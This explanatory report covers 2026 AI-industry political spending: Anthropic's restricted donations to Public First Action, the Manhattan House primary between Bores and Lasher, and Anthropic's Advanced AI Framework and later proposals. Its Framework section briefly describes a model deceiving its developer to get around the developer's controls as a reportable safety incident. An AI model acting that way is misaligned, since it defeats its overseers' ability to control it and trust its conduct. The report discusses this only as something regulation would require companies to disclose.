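In the first row, the nonprofit has to spend at least $20 million of its unrestricted money on policy work to keep election spending below half. In the second row, the restricted gift pays for $20 million of policy work, so the nonprofit needs only about $10 million from its other funds to reach the halfway mark and can spend the remaining $30 million on elections. The gift therefore raises the ceiling on election spending by $10 million, even though the gift itself may not be used for elections.

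As long as R is smaller than U, each restricted dollar raises the ceiling by 50 cents. Once R equals U, restricted money covers all the policy work that the tax rule requires, and all the unrestricted money can go to elections. Beyond that point, more restricted money doesn't raise the ceiling, as the last row shows.

These figures are illustrative because the real split between restricted and unrestricted money at Public First Action is not public, and other donors may have attached their own conditions. The 50 percent line is also uncertain, and Transformer warned that the group might have to stay far below it. If a cautious nonprofit kept elections to 40 percent of its spending, its ceilings in the first three rows would be $16 million, $24 million and $32 million, and each restricted dollar would raise the ceiling by 40 cents.

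#### The case that the restriction matters

The first limit is the strongest point in favour of the restriction. However much Anthropic gives Public First Action on these terms, the nonprofit cannot put more into elections than its other donors have supplied. A company that gives to a super PAC faces no such limit.

The restriction also determines what the gift can fund. Even in the example where $20 million from Anthropic raises the tax limit by $10 million, the other $10 million goes to extra policy work, and the nonprofit doesn't have to use the higher limit. It may prefer to lobby or to save the money for the next Congress. Raising the limit had no effect if the nonprofit never planned to approach it.

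The legal limit depends on a gift's purpose. If any gift that freed up money in a group's budget counted as a gift to its election work, no federal contractor could safely support a nonprofit with a political arm, even to pay for a narrow project. That ban would be much wider than the one the FEC describes in its guidance.

#### The case that money is interchangeable

Critics of such restrictions would argue that a restricted donation can free other money for elections, because a policy group has to pay for staff, research, lobbying and issue advertising whoever its donors are. Suppose Public First Action had $40 million in unrestricted money from other donors and planned to spend $25 million of it on policy and $15 million on elections. If Anthropic's $20 million then paid for most of the policy programme, $20 million of the unrestricted money would be free for other uses. The nonprofit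 could double its election budget to $30 million, stay at about the tax limit, and truthfully report that every dollar from Anthropic went to public education.

An audit would not settle whether this had happened. It could trace Anthropic's dollars to lobbyists and television stations, but it couldn't show what Public First Action would have done without them. That depends on its plans before the gift, which only its leaders know.

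At the end of June, the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that only $20 million of this had come from Anthropic. If none of the other gifts carried restrictions, the nonprofit had about $60 million in unrestricted money. It could then have spent up to about $40 million on elections, compared with about $30 million without Anthropic's gift.

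By 30 September, the nonprofit had sent the super PACs about $24.3 million. Jobs and Democracy received $15.4 million of this, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), and Defending Our Values received $7.9 million. The remaining $1 million went to the super PAC Public First, according to Citation Needed. The total is below both ceilings. If the nonprofit's own fundraising figure is right, it could have made all these transfers without Anthropic's money.

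But without Anthropic's money, the election spending would have cost other donors much more. The tax rule is based on a group's activity, and unspent money doesn't count. To keep $24.3 million of transfers below half of its activity, the nonprofit had to spend more than $24.3 million on other things. Other donors would have had to pay for both the transfers and the policy work, nearly $49 million in total. Anthropic's first $20 million paid for policy work and reduced their share to about $29 million. The second gift, in July, could have covered the rest of the policy work. Anthropic's restricted money therefore probably made the election spending easier to sustain, but there is no sign that the spending depended on it.

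That also makes it misleading to call the network "funded chiefly" by Anthropic, a common description that Citation Needed's tracker still used after the June figures came out. The company had supplied at most a quarter of what the nonprofit said it had raised and, under its own terms, none of what the super PACs spent. Most of the super PACs' money came through the nonprofit from donors whose names remain unknown.

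The calculation leaves out gifts made directly to a super PAC, which belong to neither R nor U. The tax rule on a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity doesn't apply to these gifts, and the super PAC can spend all of the money on elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the super PAC Public First raised about $3.4 million this way between April and June, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees.

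## April to early July 2026: money free for elections, and the New York primary

Jobs and Democracy, the Public First network's Democratic super PAC, spent about $15 million on one House primary in New York in 2026. Anthropic's restriction kept the company's own money out of that race. Most of the money spent came from unnamed donors to Public First Action, and much of the rest came from Anthropic's employees.

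### AnthroPAC

On 3 April 2026 Anthropic registered AnthroPAC, an employee-funded PAC of the kind that many large companies have. Employees may give it up to the usual $5,000 a year, and it planned to support candidates from both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). A bipartisan board oversees it, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* reported. (The newspaper described the limit as $5,000 per candidate, which seems to confuse what an employee may give the PAC with what the PAC may give a candidate.)

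AnthroPAC is small. Transformer lists 384 employee contributions to it, totalling $360,074. Dozens of people gave the full $5,000 at once, including the co-founders Jack Clark and Samuel McCandlish. Many others paid in instalments of $416, twelve of which would come to just under $5,000. It would take 200 employees giving the maximum to match the $1 million that Anthropic's chief executive gave to a super PAC a month later.

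### The gifts from Amodei and five colleagues

News reports agreed that Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the super PAC Public First in May, but differed on how much other Anthropic employees gave. The Washington Examiner reported that five others gave more than $2 million in total. InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, put the total for Amodei and the five others at just over $2.2 million.

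Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements*, its official filing for April to June, settles the matter. Six people who named Anthropic as their employer gave a total of $3,154,900:

| Donor | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 4 May | $1,000,000 |
| Peter Lofgren | 8 June | $999,900 |
| Jan Leike | 8 June | $400,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | 10 June | $250,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | 11 June | $500,000 |
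| Adam Jermyn | 22 June | $5,000 |

Without Amodei's gift the total is $2,154,900, so the Examiner was right, and the $2.2 million figure probably omits that gift by mistake. A Google DeepMind engineer gave another $250,000, and an OpenAI employee gave $5,000.

Public First passed almost all of this on to Jobs and Democracy. It started April with only $446,000, and Amodei's was its only large gift before 8 June, so at least $850,000 of the $1.3 million it sent on by 3 June must have been Amodei's. Five donors then gave it $2.4 million in four days, and on 12 June, 11 days before the New York primary, it sent Jobs and Democracy another $2 million. Jobs and Democracy was about to spend far more than that in New York, so the money almost certainly went there.

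Anthropic's staff gave about $3.4 million to the network's three super PACs, roughly a seventh of what Public First Action sent them by the end of September. Axios reported that one of the three, Jobs and Democracy, received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit in the period covered by the PAC's July filing. The PAC's previous filing had run to 3 June, so most or all of that money probably arrived in the last weeks of the New York race.

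Carson has said the nonprofit's donors include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, according to an article that the Office of Rep. Lieu reposted.

### Alex Bores and the 12th district

Alex Bores is a computer scientist who once worked for the data company Palantir. As a member of the New York State Assembly, he sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, with state senator Andrew Gounardes. The two originally wanted fines ten times as high as those in the final law, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY Democrat*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025.

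By then Bores was running for Congress in the 12th district, which covers Midtown Manhattan and the Upper East and Upper West Sides. He hoped to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring after more than three decades in Congress. The district has more than six times as many Democrats as Republicans (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026, *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*), so the Democratic primary on 23 June would almost certainly decide who got the seat.

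In November 2025, before Hochul signed the act, Leading the Future announced that it would target Bores. Alyssa Cass, a strategist for the Bores campaign, told The New Republic that the network wanted to show members of Congress that regulating AI would end their careers. Leading the Future replied that it was "flat wrong" to say it opposed regulation, and that Anthropic and its allies had started the spending war.

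The order of events in this race doesn't support that last point. When Jobs and Democracy made its first purchase for Bores, of $450,000, on 19 February, its opponents had already spent $1.1 million attacking him, according to Bloomberg. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made a better version of the argument to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war in a Manhattan congressional race*. He sees Leading the Future as a response to Anthropic's earlier support for state AI laws, which would mean the fight began in state legislatures, well before anyone bought an advertisement about Bores.

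### What each side spent

Most of the money for Bores came very late. According to Transformer, by early June Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic super PAC, had spent $4.17 million against him, and Jobs and Democracy had spent $3.01 million for him. A filing by Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) put its total at $3.9 million by 9 June. The PAC finished at $15.03 million, so more than $11 million of its reported spending came in the last two weeks. Some of that jump could be due to late reporting, because the FEC questioned whether the committee had reported its spring spending on time. Think Big finished at about $8.1 million.

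Other groups also backed Bores. By early June, You Can Push Back had spent $1.9 million and Dream NYC about $580,000. Neither belongs to the Public First network, but Dream NYC received $790,000 from Anthropic staff, apparently all from one researcher, Daniel Ziegler, whose name appears in two forms in the records. Anthropic employees also gave $263,000 to Bores's own campaign. Some OpenAI employees had given it $57,500 by early June, although OpenAI's president was helping to fund the attacks on Bores.

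Published totals for the race range from $21 million to $39 million because they count different groups. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives separate figures for the two networks, while the public radio station WYSU (2026) combines the groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Total | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $15 million | Stan | The Public First network's spending for Bores |
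| $8.1 million | Stan | Leading the Future's spending against Bores |
| $21.3 million | Sledge | Both networks' spending on Bores, with a lower figure for the Public First network |
| More than $23 million | WYSU | Groups linked to the two companies, roughly the first two rows added together |
| $27 million | Rogelberg | $19 million for Bores from all the super PACs that favour AI safety rules, and $8 million against |
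| More than $29 million | InternetUA | Both sides, apparently with a higher count of the groups for Bores |
| More than $39 million | Campbell and Wuthmann | All outside spending, including $10 million for Micah Lasher |

Leading the Future told The New Republic that five super PACs had spent $21 million on Bores. Adding the group's own $8.1 million gives $29.1 million, which matches the $29 million figure. The $10 million for Lasher brings the total to the $39 million in the last row, so the larger totals are consistent with one another.

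The $21.3 million is harder to explain. Citation Needed counts only $13.2 million for Bores from Jobs and Democracy, and adding $8.1 million to that gives exactly Sledge's total. But Citation Needed's data look incomplete, since they show Jobs and Democracy spending $16 million but raising only $2.9 million. Transformer reports that the committee raised $20.7 million and spent $20.1 million by the end of September, which fits the $15 million figure better. Small errors probably remain in every count. Jobs and Democracy PAC's treasurer told the FEC in a *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026) that the filing software had kept listing a digital advertising purchase after the seller refunded it.

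These totals include no known spending by Anthropic or OpenAI themselves. Reports of a "proxy war" between the two companies are fairly accurate about the donors' employers and allies, but not about where the money came from.

### What the advertisements said

Leading the Future began with the argument it makes in Washington, warning in an early advertisement that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation" (quoted in Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

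By January Think Big had shifted its attacks to Bores's time at Palantir and spent $326,000 on an advertisement about it. Bores sent a cease-and-desist letter alleging that the advertisement made false statements, but the group didn't back down, according to City & State (2026). The attack was better suited to Manhattan Democrats, who had more reason to dislike a company whose software has reportedly helped pick military targets than to worry about innovation. It was also an odd choice for Leading the Future, whose donors include a co-founder of Palantir.

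Both sides ran ads during a televised debate in June. According to Fortune (2026), three of the five commercials in one break were about Bores. In one, Think Big claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. In the next, a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC that Trump's biggest donors had funded to destroy Bores. Another presented him as a champion of the working class.

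Neither of those two supportive messages relied on viewers caring about the details of AI safety. One presented the attacks on Bores as a reason to vote for him, which was possible only because Leading the Future had made him its best-known target.

### How Lasher won

Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, won with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, got 11 percent, Nina Schwalbe, who rose late in the race, got 7 percent, and George Conway, a lawyer known for opposing Trump, got 6 percent, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

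Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. He also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them on protecting children. Bores called AI "the fight of our time" when he conceded, according to West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is "the Fight of Our Time"*.

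#### Did the attacks beat Bores?

Leading the Future set out to stop Bores, and he lost by about four points. With a margin that small, $8.1 million of attacks could have decided the race. The Washington Examiner wrote that the spending helped Lasher win.

But there were plenty of other reasons for Lasher to win. He ran as the most experienced candidate, Nadler and Hochul endorsed him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million helping him, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Lasher had worked for both Nadler and Bloomberg. He was already leading in a mid-May poll. Bores's supporters also outspent Leading the Future by about two to one, so if the attacks moved votes, it is unclear why the larger sum spent supporting Bores didn't move more.

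Leading the Future didn't take credit either. When Axios asked about the loss, its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing candidates who support a national AI framework.

#### Did the attacks help him?

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued the opposite. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Before the vote, Jobs and Democracy had called the two-way race between Bores and Lasher proof that the attacks had backfired. WYSU, which had no stake in the result, also concluded that the heavy advertising seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile.

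This is plausible for a state legislator running against a Kennedy, but the rise in the polls is weak evidence for it. Candidates in crowded races often start in single digits and climb as voters settle on two or three names. More importantly, the attacks drew in at least $15 million of advertising for Bores, which should have raised his support even if no voter minded the attacks. A clear rise in the winter polls would be better evidence for Calvin's view, because Leading the Future was then spending on the race and Jobs and Democracy wasn't.

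#### What either side gained

Kovacevich thought both networks had failed. Leading the Future hadn't kept a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, and Public First Action couldn't claim to have elected a champion of regulation. That reading fits the facts best. Lasher and Bores would probably vote alike on AI in Congress, so the two networks spent about $23 million on a choice that made little difference to AI policy.

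The spending makes more sense as a message to other politicians, which is how Kovacevich explained it. Bores wrote the RAISE Act and faced $8.1 million in attacks, while Lasher co-sponsored it and faced none from the industry. A cautious legislator might conclude that voting for AI rules is safe but leading on them is risky. That would be a problem for Public First Action and useful to Leading the Future, because bills need someone to write them. Public First Action kept its promise that legislators who lead on AI rules wouldn't stand alone, but its help wasn't enough.

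A result in Utah the same day pointed the other way. The Republican Doug Fiefia, who had repeatedly criticised AI super PACs, won his race for the state Senate after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. One state race doesn't outweigh the most expensive AI fight in the country, but it suggests that politicians have less reason to fear leading on the issue.

AI may not have mattered much to most voters. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's. The rise matches danieleth's prediction that a public fight between the networks would make AI more important to voters, but the low rank suggests that the issue was still far from deciding elections.

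The cost fell more heavily on the Public First network. Bores accounted for about four-fifths of everything that Jobs and Democracy had spent on independent expenditures by December. At the end of June the network's three super PACs had about $2.1 million left between them, while Leading the Future's lead super PAC had $31.5 million. (The Washington Examiner's figure of $1.8 million for the three seems to omit the Republican one.)

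### The $80 million claim

On 30 June, a week after the primary, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million since its founding, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Axios reported that its organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's spending on candidates who favour regulation. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million in February.

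If the figures are right, the nonprofit had raised about $60 million by 20 June. By Carson's account it had raised at least $55 million by April, so it took in at most about $5 million over the next two months and then $20 million in ten days. That jump probably came from a few very large gifts rather than a broad public reaction, although rich donors may well have been reacting to the primary too. Some of the $20 million could also have been pledges. Axios's source spoke only of money that Anthropic had donated, so Anthropic could still have promised money.

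The super PACs' balances show that little of the new money had reached them by the end of June. According to the article that the Office of Rep. Lieu reposted, Public First Action had spent $20 million as of July. That figure may loosely describe the whole network's election spending. If it refers to the nonprofit alone, at least $15 million of it had gone to the super PACs, leaving $5 million or less for everything else. The nonprofit would then have needed to do much more policy work before the end of its tax year to satisfy the primary-activity rule. It would also have had at least $15 million of Anthropic's first gift still unspent.

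## July 2026: the second $20 million, the policies it was meant to promote, and the objections

Anthropic announced a second $20 million donation to Public First Action on 21 July 2026, four weeks after the New York primary. This time it stated the limit on the money in the announcement and asked for much tougher regulation than it had in February.

### The new wording of the limit

In July Anthropic said the limit on both gifts covered federal, state and local elections. In April its spokesperson had mentioned only federal elections. Either the spokesperson had described the February terms incompletely, or the company and the nonprofit had since widened them. Anthropic didn't say which.

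The wording covers only candidates, so Public First Action can apparently spend the money on a state ballot measure about AI. The terms are stricter on advertising than the FEC's test of express advocacy. Read literally, they would rule out an advertisement that praises a member of Congress mainly to help that member win, even if it ends by asking viewers to phone the member's office. But an advertisement's purpose is hard to prove, and outsiders cannot enforce a private gift agreement. Like the February gift, the new one could also free other donors' money for elections.

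Stating the limit up front improved the press coverage. Reuters had misreported the purpose of the February gift, but this time it called Public First Action a lobbying organisation and quoted the limit.

### What had changed since February

Anthropic's main new argument was based on one of its own models, Claude Mythos Preview, which earlier in the year had discovered thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic released the model only to a limited group of cyber defenders, through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix the flaws before attackers exploited them. The company warned that such a model could threaten hospitals and the energy grid in the wrong hands.

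The episode helps explain why Anthropic now called transparency "insufficient". A transparency law could have required the company to publish what Mythos Preview could do, but it wouldn't have required the company to hold the model back. Anthropic chose to hold it back, and a competitor might choose to release a similar model.

| Subject | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The first priority | Still wanted, but not enough |
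| Safety testing | No specific request | Developers must test models that pose catastrophic risk |
| Independent evaluation | No request | Required |
| Penalties | No request | Civil penalties to enforce safe practices |
| Dangerous models | No power to stop them | Governments should ultimately be able to slow or block their deployment |
| Security | No request | Developers must maintain a robust security programme |
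| Preemption | Opposed unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards | Not mentioned in the statement, but covered in the Advanced AI Framework |
| Competition with China and other authoritarian states | Export controls on AI chips | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against illicit access to models and "distillation attacks" |

(Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one, which is a cheap way to copy some of its abilities.)

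The February column lists the priorities of the politicians Public First Action would work with, as Anthropic described them, while the July column lists Anthropic's own positions. Anthropic didn't say in July that the nonprofit would campaign for every item. It described the donation more loosely, as one way to raise the "salience" of the debate, and called on both policymakers and candidates to propose measures. That comes close to electoral politics even without any election spending, since candidates mostly care about an issue when they think voters do.

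### The models that Anthropic had to withdraw

By July the federal government had already blocked two of Anthropic's models without any new law. On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order on AI innovation and security, which centred on a voluntary 30-day review of new models, according to Digital Applied (2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode and notes that the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

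Anthropic left all this out of the July statement, but it affects how the request for a blocking power looks. Anthropic had just lost its best products for 19 days, and it was asking Congress to let the government block models. But it wanted that power to come with published grounds and a right of appeal, and in June the government had acted without Congress's approval or any such procedure. Anthropic had published its detailed proposal by the day of the withdrawal, so the safeguards in it probably weren't a response to the withdrawal.

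### The Advanced AI Framework

That proposal is the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June alongside a separate plan for the economy. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

The Framework applies to a developer whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. For example, it would apply to a company that earns $2 billion a year from AI and has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The laws in California, New York and Illinois wouldn't cover that model because they start at 10²⁶ operations.

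The company would have to test the model for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses each risk and names the corporate officer responsible, and it would certify every year that it had complied. When it released a significantly more capable model to the public, it would publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities and test results. At least every six months, it would publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including any much riskier ones that only its own staff used.

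Within six months of the law's enactment, the company would have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in it. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, get access to the company's most capable models, and publish a review saying whether it agreed with the company about the level of risk. Anthropic acknowledges that few such evaluators exist and that companies might shop around for a lenient one. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

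The company would also have to protect its models from theft, regularly test its security by trying to break into its own systems, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving the developer, outside a test, to get around the developer's controls, if that significantly raises the risk of catastrophe. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Fines for skipping evaluations or failing to report incidents would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

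#### The power to block a model

Anthropic was less sure how the government should stop a dangerous model, and offered options instead of a single recommendation. In the main one, an agency could act in four situations:

1. The company hasn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
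4. The company's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, or stop the company from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model that was already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first and forbid it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

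Forbidding the agency to use its own judgement would create a serious weakness. If a qualified evaluator with enough time and access missed a danger, and the company missed it too, none of the four grounds would apply, and the agency could not act even if it disagreed with both. Anthropic presents this restriction as optional and hopes government will eventually be able to do evaluations itself, which would help.

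The Framework's second half covers how governments can make attacks less damaging, whoever builds the models. For biology, it recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for new pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment. For cybersecurity, it recommends that the national agency prepare to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported software flaws as it does now, and to deal with them in under seven days.

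#### Compared with the state laws

In July Anthropic called the Framework the strongest proposal from any frontier lab or policymaker so far. That's a fair claim about the blocking power, which the three state laws lack, but the Framework is weaker than two of those laws on incident reporting. It allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours.

The difference matters because Anthropic would let Congress preempt state laws if the federal law matched or exceeded the Framework's strongest measures, and only on the subjects the federal law covered. States could still regulate other matters, such as child safety, and complying with the federal law wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits under state law. But Anthropic lists reporting duties among the things Congress could take over, so a federal law with a 15-day deadline could meet Anthropic's conditions and replace the stricter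 deadlines in New York and Illinois.

### From blocking releases to slowing development

By November Anthropic's chief executive wanted the government to be able to stop companies from training dangerous models as well as releasing them, though the company had not moved steadily toward that position.

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that preventing risks was no longer enough, and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. A month later, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which was weaker than the Framework. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50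 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have overridden some state AI laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and said it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law. The June withdrawal gives the second claim some support, because the Commerce Department did not need proof of imminent mass casualties to act then. Hashim also linked to criticism from Alex Bores, whom the Public First network had backed in New York.

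Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated the Framework into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He objected that lawmakers treat a circulated bill as a statement of what you are asking for, so a weak one sets a bad starting point. Cimino's explanation accounts for the missing September ideas but not for the word "imminent", since the Framework's test in June was a "significant risk" and did not require the harm to be imminent. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

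On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, that companies would have to assess a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, before its release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do. To control the pace of frontier development, an agency would set capability thresholds, and a company couldn't go ahead with a model that crossed one unless safety and security had improved to match. In a second post, Parekh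 calls the result close to a "license to train".

| Proposal | When the government could act | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Framework, June | Missing or poor evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Deployment, and in extreme cases continued use |
| Draft bill, October | A foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Release or use |
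| Amodei's essay, November | A model fails to meet safety requirements, including those tied to its capabilities | Release and internal training |

The speed limit, the newest part, would require a company that trained a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic had adopted a voluntary wait of only 14 days, though Amodei said the period might grow. The company also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. A company that waits alone loses ground to competitors who don't, which is a reasonable argument for a law, but Anthropic hasn't yet accepted the delay it wants to impose on everyone.

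Amodei also wrote that federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states can add to. That position is better for the states than the Framework's, and would avoid the problem with New York's and Illinois's reporting deadlines if Congress applied it to reporting.

### The regulatory capture dispute

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has gained control of the agency that regulates it. Anthropic's critics use the term more loosely, for rules that protect the firm asking for them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, applied it to Amodei's November plan. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sacks argued that large labs with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

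Anthropic still answers the general charge as it did in February, saying that such rules bring more scrutiny to companies like itself and spare small developers. It had already asked for exemptions for smaller developers in an earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*.

#### Who would have to comply

The Framework's thresholds make it possible to check Anthropic's answer. These four companies are invented:

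| Company | Operations to train its largest model | Annual AI revenue | Annual AI research spending | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business that builds small custom models | 10²³ | $1 billion | $100 million | No |
| Start-up with a large model | 2 × 10²⁵ | $100 million | $300 million | No |
| New lab with rich investors | 5 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| Established frontier developer | 10²⁷ | $20 billion | $10 billion | Yes |

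The Framework doesn't cover Sacks's small custom models or most start-ups. Parekh reports that the November rules would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic has the stronger argument about who would have to comply, at least for now. But it suggests that lawmakers might later add a threshold based on a model's capabilities, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. Depending on how lawmakers wrote it, that threshold could cover much smaller developers.

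However, the exemption has a safety drawback. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially ones anyone can download and modify. Exempting more companies weakens the charge of regulatory capture but leaves more of these models outside the rules.

#### What compliance would cost

Sacks's argument about fixed costs is stronger. Companies have to pay for testing, reports, evaluators and computer security whatever their revenue. Sacks gave no figure and the Framework contains none, but if compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of the established developer's AI revenue in the table and 40 percent of the new lab's. The burden would be heavier for the new lab but probably not prohibitive, because $20 million is only about 1.3 percent of its $1.5 billion annual research budget. Fines rise with revenue, so they would be larger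 for the established developer.

Anthropic also has a less obvious advantage because it already does some of what it wants the law to require. In October it agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times. A rival with no such arrangement would have to change more. So the rules could bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours" and still help Anthropic if they burden its competitors more.

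The November waiting period could have a similar effect, depending on what triggers it. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies to a model that advances the frontier, so a law with the same trigger would mostly delay whichever company was ahead. If every company instead had to wait whenever it improved on its own previous model, companies that were behind would lose time too, and the leader could stay ahead more easily.

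Anthropic's commercial interest is most obvious in two policies in the July statement that Sacks's criticism doesn't cover. Tighter export controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, and action against distillation would make its models harder to copy. There are serious security reasons for both, but they also protect Anthropic's business, and the promise of more scrutiny doesn't change that.

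However, a company seeking protection would normally want one set of national rules and immunity from lawsuits for following them. The Framework rejects that immunity, and Amodei's November position lets states add their own rules. The leaked October draft is the critics' best evidence because it would have set a high bar for government action and preempted some state laws. Hashim read it as a victory for Anthropic's business interests over its stated concern for safety.

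#### The same worry from the left

In September, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) similarly wanted regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

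The November essay partly answers these objections, since Amodei asked Congress to make the rules mandatory and give an agency the power to enforce them. That addresses self-policing but not Noah's concern about who writes the rules. The October draft shows that Anthropic was willing to write them in full, including the definitions.

The wider response to the essay was mixed. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Yet on the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who is one of Leading the Future's largest donors, called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. According to Parekh, they named no role for government and no means of enforcement, which left open the question the two political networks had spent the year fighting over.

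### The Campaign Legal Center's objection to both sides

The Campaign Legal Center, whose study came out on 29 September, objects to the spending whichever policy it supports. It argues that when an industry's largest companies dominate the debate about their own regulation, they keep everyone else from being heard and tend to get the policies they paid for. It compares AI companies with the oil and drug industries, which have spent heavily on elections and lobbying for years.

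The study's example of a neglected concern is data centres. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building them in their own area, mostly because of concerns about the environment and quality of life. The study also mentions lost jobs, threats to privacy and faked political advertisements.

Anthropic's defence, from February, is that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others shaped AI policy. If most people want more regulation, as the poll it cited then suggests, money that promotes regulation hardly drowns out their views. But this only partly answers the objection, since a voter who wants more regulation because of a nearby data centre gets little from a campaign about biological weapons and state preemption. None of the four priorities Anthropic announced in February mentioned data centres or jobs, and the July gift was meant to make its chosen issues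 more prominent.

The study is less accurate about what Anthropic's money was for. It names Anthropic among the donors who together gave more than $180 million "in an open effort to elect candidates". Anthropic's $40 million, which presumably makes up more than a fifth of that total, came with terms that forbade using it to elect candidates. The center could reply that lobbying and policy advertising are also ways to buy influence, and it describes lobbying as an entrenched part of the problem.

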